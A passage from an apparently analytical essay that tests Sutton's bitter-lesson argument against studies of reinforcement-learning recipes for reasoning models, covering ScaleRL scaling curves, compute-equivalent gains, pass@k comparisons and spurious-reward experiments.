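Developers who can't afford the next tenfold increase in compute can try to get more from what they have by changing the training recipe. If most of the progress in reasoning models came from such changes, that would weaken premise 3, which credits compute. But Sutton warned against only one of the two kinds of change that the word "recipe" covers.

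### General procedures and built-in knowledge

Every recipe contains general procedures, which work the same way whatever the subject, and some also contain knowledge of a particular subject that people have written in. The rule that turns rewards into parameter changes is a general procedure, while o1-ioi's routine for choosing which contest programs to submit builds in knowledge of programming contests. Sutton warns against built-in knowledge, but general procedures are the "means" that researchers needed before computation could outperform such knowledge in speech recognition.

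Part of a training recipe is general if a developer could use it unchanged when moving from mathematics to chemistry. By this test, numerical precision is clearly general, while a reward for citing the right theorem is specific to mathematics. Some other common parts of a recipe are harder to classify.

A length limit belongs with the general procedures because it works the same way in any subject and contains no knowledge of how to solve problems. Developers do choose its value with certain problems in mind, and a limit that suits competition mathematics could cut off a long software task halfway. But a developer with more compute can raise the limit, as DeepSeek did late in R1-Zero's training.

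A problem curriculum, which selects or orders the training problems, may or may not rely on human knowledge of the subject. A teacher who puts fractions before algebra is using knowledge of mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead sorted their problems by how often a small language model could solve them, a rule that would work just as well for chemistry.

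A format reward is general if it only requires the answer to appear where a program can find it. It is closer to built-in knowledge if it also prescribes how the model should reach the answer. Tang and colleagues designed a reward to make their smaller model structure and check its reasoning. That reward lies somewhere in between, because it is based on a view of good reasoning but includes no knowledge of a particular subject.

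### The ScaleRL study

The best evidence about how much general procedures matter comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to compare parts of existing recipes, and combined the best of them into a recipe called ScaleRL.

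Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then took it repeatedly through a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which the team had held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. The team described how the share of right answers, or pass rate, rose with compute by the formula

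$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is 2 when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, a tenfold increase in compute centred on $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 52% of the total gain, and with $B = 2$ it brings 82%.

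A low ceiling is much worse than a slow start. Suppose two recipes have the same starting rate ($R_0 = 0.20$), exponent ($B = 1$) and midpoint ($C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}000$ GPU-hours), but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. Both ceilings come from Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and the other values are illustrative.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with ceiling 0.52 | Pass rate with ceiling 0.61 |
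|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.360 | 0.405 |
| 20,000 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| 200,000 | 0.517 | 0.606 |

At 200,000 hours, the recipe with the lower ceiling has reached 0.517, still below the 0.573 that the other recipe reached with a tenth of the compute. The better recipe passes 0.52 after about 7,100 hours, but the other would never reach that score with any amount of compute. More compute can make up for slower progress, though. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ doubles, the model can still reach the same scores with twice as much compute.

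Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run and comparing the second half with the prediction. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula to the first 50,000, excluding the unsteady start, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the predicted curve closely.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the fitted values for that run imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. If it started at 0.20, the prediction covered a rise of about two points, which is roughly the margin of error the team found by repeating a shorter run three times. The test shows that the curve kept flattening as expected. It also supports this formula over the power law commonly used for pretraining, which gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same hours and 0.74 when the fit began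 slightly later. A ceiling estimated from the early part of a run therefore depends heavily on the type of curve chosen.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

The team began with a basic recipe close to GRPO, the group-based method that DeepSeek used, and changed one thing at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. One of the most important choices was the loss function, the formula that converts rewards into updates to the model. They compared three variants, which differ mainly in how they limit each update.

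DAPO raises GRPO's clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from the usual 20% to 28%, but keeps the limit on decreases at 20%. This gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely and helps keep the model's answers varied.

GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, so clipping applies to the answer as a unit. CISPO, which MiniMax used to train its M1 model, also avoids dropping individual tokens, by capping their weight in the update instead.

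Both GSPO and CISPO reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO because it did slightly better late in training and was easier to set up. CISPO gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas changing DAPO's upper limit changed its performance ceiling. GSPO was also robust to its settings, but some runs suddenly broke down. The team could recover runs of the 8-billion-parameter model by going back to a saved copy, but a larger model became unstable again even after repeated restarts.

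DAPO's sensitivity also casts doubt on one of the study's headline comparisons. ScaleRL beat a recipe labelled "DeepSeek", which clipped the ratio at the usual 20%. But DeepSeek let the ratio reach 11 in the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, so the comparison may understate what its recipe could do.

Numerical precision made a surprisingly large difference. When Khatri and colleagues followed MiniMax in using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer, which produces the score for each possible token, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Because of rounding, the program that writes answers and the one that updates the model can give the same token different probabilities, the kind of mismatch that made Tang and colleagues' training collapse. If one gives 0.200 and the other 0.210, the ratio is 1.05 even though the model hasn't changed, and the training treats this error as a real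 difference.

Other choices mainly affected speed. Usually, the chips that write answers and the chips that update the model spend time waiting for each other. A method called PipelineRL sends each new version of the model to the writing chips immediately, even mid-answer, which got the model to its ceiling much sooner. Different ways of averaging the loss and scaling the advantages also had little effect on the ceiling. The team counts problem curricula among the choices that mainly affect speed, though in the early runs the ceiling rose when they stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

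These results changed when the team started from the finished recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had nearly the same ceiling, within the margin of 0.02, including the one without 32-bit precision and the one with the DAPO loss. The versions now differed mostly in speed. For example, $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO.

This is probably because several of these fixes address the same fault. Rounding errors do the most damage to losses that depend on precise clipping, so a team can either reduce the errors or choose a loss that tolerates them. The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were reaching the length limit, so its ceiling of 0.52 may partly reflect a training run that was about to break down.

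The early experiments seem to count against premise 3, but the later ones look more favorable. A faulty training recipe can prevent more compute from improving the model at all. But once the recipe is sound, no single clever choice seems to determine how much the model can improve.

### A limit of the method or of the model

The formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues also kept ScaleRL's algorithm the same and varied the setting around it:

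| Setting | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-parameter run | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batch, 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

All three changes require more computation per step, and all three raised the ceiling. The larger model raised it by ten points. It also surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though it had used far more compute in pretraining. So 0.61 is not the limit of ScaleRL, or of reinforcement learning in general.

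The first row shows how soon returns diminish when only compute grows. With $B = 1.92$, about 80% of the gain comes within a tenfold increase in compute, from roughly 800 to 8,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 covers a ten-thousandfold increase without flattening in this way. OpenAI may have added problems or lengthened answers as compute grew, but it hasn't published enough to confirm this.

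Small experiments can also be misleading about which setting is best. Training with longer answers takes more than four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain. If both versions start at 0.20, the fitted curve for long answers overtakes the one for short answers at about 40,000 GPU-hours. A team that had only 16,000 GPU-hours would conclude that long answers were worse. A method that wins with little compute may lose with a lot, a pattern that Khatri and colleagues connect with Sutton's essay.

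Tan and colleagues provide a broader comparison of models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that each model got wrong. They call this share the test loss, $L$, and describe it by

$$\log L = -k \log C + E,$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ sets the starting level and $k$ is the rate of learning. If $k$ were 0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors and reduce an error rate of 50% to 40%.

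This formula has no ceiling below a perfect score. That may not contradict ScaleRL, because Tan and colleagues describe their runs as covering a phase of rapid improvement, and nobody can tell from the steep part of an S-shaped curve where it will level off. The formula predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well from smaller models. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage of extra size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially did better than the largest one because it could take more training steps.

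The pretrained model also mattered apart from its size. When Tan and colleagues applied the same training to Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved about 50% of the held-out problems, while the largest Qwen model solved about 59%. This gap, which did not come from the reinforcement learning recipe, is as big as the one that Khatri and colleagues closed with 32-bit precision.

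The number of different problems can also limit training. Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training fixed, a model trained on the same problems up to 25 times did about as well as one trained on fresh problems. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted, adapting too closely to the training problems and doing worse on new ones.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined how to divide a fixed budget of sampled answers, which equals the number of problems per step times the number of answers per problem times the number of steps. Using about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time, they varied the number of answers per problem, or group size, from 8 to 2,048. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups improved more slowly but for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to 512 on the easier problems,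 after which larger groups brought no further benefit.

Progress stalled with 8 answers per problem because the method needed more samples, though a developer could mistake this for the method's limit. Cheng and colleagues attribute the later plateau to the fixed model and problem set, and found that it came at different points for different models. When they reduced the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of answers per problem stopped rising at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from changing this number, but they varied it only between 8 and 32 and kept the total batch the same.

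Cheng and colleagues also found that the best training recipe depends on how hard the problems are. On easier problems, training went best with a bonus for varied answers and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but on hard problems these two terms made training unstable. A program can make the choice by measuring how often the model already succeeds, so the choice doesn't require knowledge of mathematics. But somebody had to discover this rule, and it might need revision for other kinds of problems.

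Together, the three studies suggest that the ceiling depends on the combination of recipe, model, problems and length limit. A poor recipe can lower it considerably. Among sound recipes, the ceiling depends more on the model, problems and length limit, which developers can improve with more pretraining, new problems and longer answers. This supports claim (a), as long as pretraining, the problem set and answer length all grow together. It gives much less support to the idea that a developer can keep improving one model by adding only reinforcement learning compute.

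### What produced the original jump

These studies compare recipes for models that could already reason at length, so they don't explain the jump from ordinary language models to o1. To estimate the size of that jump, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

Ho and Berg take several models from the same company, most usefully OpenAI's GPT series, plot each model's score on a test against its pretraining compute, and fit an S-shaped curve. They then find how much compute the curve requires to match the reasoning model's score, and divide that amount by the compute used for the model's non-reasoning counterpart. For o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9. The trend therefore suggests that GPT-4o would have scored as well as o1, without any training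 in reasoning, if it had used about nine times as much compute.

Across the tests and pairs of models, the estimated gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. If the gain was tenfold, even 20% more compute would still leave more than an eightfold gain to explain. They think the gain was plausibly larger than the one from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on these tests.

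Their estimate has several weaknesses, which they discuss openly:

- The reasoning models also think for longer, and the comparison of training compute leaves out what their longer answers cost.
- There are few models to fit a curve to, and some of the tests may have leaked into the training data.
- The answer varies between tests. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.
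- Newer models in a series benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve credits the whole improvement to compute.

Crediting compute with gains that came from better methods makes the estimate too low. Suppose scores rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but 5 of those points come from better methods. A reasoning model that gains 20 points then appears to match a tenfold increase in compute. With methods held fixed, matching that gain would take 20/15 = 1.33 tenfold increases, or about 22 times the compute. Longer thinking makes the estimate too high if the aim is to measure the training recipe alone. Neither correction is precise enough to replace the central estimate.

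Another concern was that Ho and Berg had to guess which models to pair. Like Ord, they assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 make this more believable. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, both models had a pretraining loss of 0.279, and they scored 132.9 and 140.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index. The equal losses make it unlikely that better pretraining caused the gain, though they don't prove that the models have the same base. The loss also didn't change between o1 and GPT-4o, which supports the other main pair.

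*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year overall. A tenfold gain from one change is large, but at that rate, other changes would add up to as much in about 15 months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in the article that accompanied the December 2026 figures, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply to the same post notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since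 the statement covers only "most" of its models.

Kaplan's statement is strong evidence, because he can see figures that outside researchers have to estimate. But the algorithmic progress it covers includes better pretraining as well as better reinforcement learning recipes. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for the best model it had released by the end of 2026. Kaplan was also making a policy argument, that laws defining frontier models by their training compute will miss some of the most capable ones if capability no longer depends closely on the compute in a training run.

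### Whether recipes and compute can be separated

On a simple reading, these figures refute premise 3. Reasoning training had the same effect as ten times more pretraining, with very little extra training compute. Anthropic then advanced the frontier with runs that outsiders would have thought too small. In both cases, the gain seems to have come from a better idea rather than from the additional computation Sutton expected to produce it.

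The main reply is that many ideas help only when there is plenty of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute in a small run but give a fourfold improvement in a run 100,000 times larger. In a real example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, increases with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

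In such cases, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the idea adds little without the compute, which itself achieves less without the idea. In the example of the two ceilings, the better recipe leads by 4.5 points at 2,000 GPU-hours and by almost 9 at 200,000. One could accurately attribute the extra 4.4 points to either the recipe or the hundredfold increase in compute.

GRPO produced modest gains with a small model in early 2024 and large gains with R1-Zero, which also shows how much an algorithm's results depend on the rest of the training setup, including the base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That share fits Ho and Berg's estimate, but it was effective because DeepSeek had already trained a strong base model.

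Finding good recipes also takes a lot of compute. The longest ScaleRL run used at most a quarter of the project's GPU-hours, and much of the rest went to testing alternatives. Most parts of the final recipe were other people's ideas, but Khatri and colleagues had to run long experiments to learn which ones still helped at scale. They note that most universities can't afford this kind of research. Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic. According to 机器之心, he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

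Some evidence from timing favours new recipes over cheaper computation as the source of the gain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of pseudonymous notes begun in 2024, compares how quickly each company's best models improved. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up because they had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheaper computation would have helped both at about the same time, so it can't easily explain a gap of more than a year. However, the data are sparse, and Anthropic may have needed more chips before it could use the method on a large scale. Anthropic might also have sped up because AI agents had begun to help with its research.

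The reply would also make premise 3 impossible to disprove, because every useful idea would count as a product of compute if somebody had tested it on expensive chips. The 32-bit fix would count, even though it required an understanding of the software and very little extra computation. MiniMax's researchers traced a fault to small differences between two programs, and repairing it raised the ceiling by nine points in Khatri and colleagues' early runs. So premise 3 is wrong if it means that compute produced the gains without help from new ideas.

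It is more defensible if it means that the ideas made compute useful. Computing the last layer more precisely and capping a token's weight require no knowledge of mathematics. Nearly all of the choices that mattered in ScaleRL would pass the chemistry test, as Sutton advises in claim (c) for the parts that people build in. The exception is the program that marks the answers, which recognises when two differently written expressions are equal by using algebra software that contains mathematical knowledge people wrote into it.

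## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what pretraining supplied

A training method can be general and still contribute little discovery. Sutton wants systems that make discoveries for themselves, but a base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human problem-solving before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, most of the discovery happened in pretraining, on text in which people had worked things out. Any solutions the base model couldn't reach would have come from search and learning.

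An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish these possibilities. R1-Zero's 62-point gain on the AIME could come from solving new problems or from solving the same ones more reliably. Researchers therefore give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem.

### What pass@k measures

The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the problem contributes $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of these values. To estimate it, researchers usually generate $n$ answers to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

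$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from $n$ answers include a correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
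| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is 30 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. The base model overtakes it at 69 attempts per problem. Many researchers treat pass@k at a large $k$ as the boundary of what a model can solve, and by that standard the training made this model worse.

### The crossing curves

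Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with versions trained by GRPO. The training rewarded only correct answers. They used six tests, ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME, and allowed each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

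The trained models led at small $k$ on every test, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On a problem set named after Google's Minerva model, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. Longer training widened the gap. The next table follows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on olympiad-style problems:

| Training steps | pass@1, new problems (%) | pass@256, new problems (%) |
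|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came after them.

Lucky guesses could produce the same curves. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that the base model relied more on luck than the trained model did. The curves crossed in the same way in programming,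 where passing every test by chance is almost impossible.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training, the model solved 29 school problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

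Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did better than its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested, so further training doesn't have to lower pass@k at large $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new patterns of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning doesn't. However, R1 got much of its reasoning from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. The comparison shows that the small model could learn something it lacked, but not whether R1 had learned it during reinforcement learning or pretraining.

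### Objections to the comparison

Yue and colleagues tested models far smaller than R1-Zero, with far shorter training runs, and DeepSeek had seen little improvement from reinforcement learning on small models. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change that.

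pass@k at a large $k$ may also be a poor guide to what the training taught, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue. Suppose a model gets one of eight training attempts right. If its true success rate is about 1/8, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about one in 700 trillion. No further training on that problem can raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so cost it other problems. Most updates in standard training are of this kind. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through its problem set, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

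Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO gets no signal when all eight attempts are wrong, but their reward of −1 for a wrong answer can still push a model away from approaches that fail.

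Researchers also disagree about what counts as an ability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can write any proof. If that is enough to count as an ability, reinforcement learning can never add one. Any useful definition therefore needs a cutoff, and researchers choose different ones.

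If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a user with a reliable checker needs 100 attempts on average, which is practical, but a user without one can't tell the right answer from the 99 wrong ones. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 60%, the model becomes useful even without a checker, though its pass@256 for the problem hardly changes. In Sutton's terms, the training has stored the result of a search in the model's parameters, as AlphaZero's training did.

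AlphaZero's improved network also helped the next search find better moves. Sutton's claim would have much stronger support if reinforcement learning had a similar effect in language models, so that a problem the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts was solved once in 100 after some training and reliably after more. Several studies have looked for this effect.

### Studies that find expansion

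In 2025, Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project tried a much longer run. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's reasoning, and used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring, such as periodically replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek had done. According to *BroRL* (2025), the run used 16 answers per problem, and performance levelled off after 3,000 steps. The ProRL team concluded that long training expands what a model can solve.

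Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's authors, later tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model was right 96% of the time and its starting model 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts, so the gain was in reliability. On three other puzzles, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, which is consistent with training having expanded the range of problems it could solve.

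Across all the tests, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The losses may be overstated, because a model with more varied answers is more likely to guess correctly over thousands of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. That is a difference of three problems, and guessing could have played a part because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Even so, the gains were small. The comparison is also weak evidence about what pretraining alone supplied, because the starting model had already learned from R1.

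The timing of these gains is unclear. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training concentrates on answers the model already favours, which may narrow its range, and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the reverse on two tests when they followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps. The number of problems it could solve rose briefly, then fell back. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the widening stage. *BroRL* restarted ProRL's stalled progress by raising the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512, so at least part of the plateau came from too little exploration.

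Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four symbolic systems so that models couldn't have memorised the problems. In one, which imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25. Combining two settings adds them letter by letter, returning to A after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps of GRPO on 12,800 problems, each a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

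Before training, a model failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Training made 22.6% of those problems reliably solvable, which Wang and colleagues define as a success rate of at least one in eight. The model's average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%.

The proposed explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If practice raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or 17%. Making each step 2.3 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole chain 69 times as likely to succeed.

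Whether this is a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed, $k$. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so someone using a larger $k$ would say that it could already solve the problem. Most of the starting models had also had further training after pretraining. But the models never received a worked solution to a chained problem or practised solving one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Sutton's claim than ProRL, though its tasks were much simpler. After training, the Llama and Gemma models also did worse on some single operations they had previously done well.

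A third study reports the largest gains, but it used help from a stronger model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they first sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. Finally, they used GRPO to train the smaller model on problems of suitable difficulty.

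The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before.

The new solutions may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with the imitation step alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. Two tables give different pass@1 scores for the Qwen2.5-7B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems (63.9% and 46.1%), although the pass@256 scores agree. A model that had learned from R1 also solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt before the curriculum. This surprisingly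 low score suggests that something in the test, such as a short limit on answers, lowered the models' scores. If so, some of the gain may have come from learning to work within the limit.

The result still points to a practical remedy for problems on which every attempt fails, because a few dozen examples may be enough to supply the first successes. Adding solutions from outside falls short of what Sutton asks for, but it gives the model far less help than full distillation does.

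### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing ability, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the answer key with progressively worse rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for 300 steps. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

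| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, although the coin toss contained no information about mathematics. General Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, but the effect mostly didn't carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong. Even for the Qwen model, the effect nearly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model's training data. On that test, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

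Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 65% of its answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Reinforcement learning raised the share to about 90%, even with useless rewards. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the score would have risen by about 8 points, to 57.6%. Writing code more often therefore accounts for well under half of the 21.4-point gain, unless training also made the answers with code more accurate.

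According to the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set limit, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.90 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 1, so clipping never cuts off its upward pushes. It does cut off downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. On balance, random pushes therefore raise the probability of tokens the model already favored.

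*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports in its review of the dispute that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The official chat template, the fixed text around each question, also lowered the Qwen model's score before training, so part of the apparent improvement only made up for a bad prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

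*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because other researchers found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. On that view, the strength of the starting model matters most. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this view with an experiment that gave random rewards to OLMo, Qwen and Llama models for their answers to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random updates can apparently strengthen a useful behaviour the model already has when something in the prompt elicits it.

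These experiments show that a higher score on an old test can't establish that a model has gained a new ability, especially if it is a Qwen model. They don't show that correct rewards are useless, since correct rewards did best on the newest problems. The same doubt applies to the case against reinforcement learning, because Yue and colleagues also relied mainly on Qwen2.5. If a base model has already learned much of competition mathematics, later training has less to add.

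### Where in an answer the gain lies

Another way to find out what training adds is to transfer parts of it to the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

In one experiment, the base model generated the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the trained model's top token was used. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The 95% interval is wide, from 77% to 109%, but on MATH-500 the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

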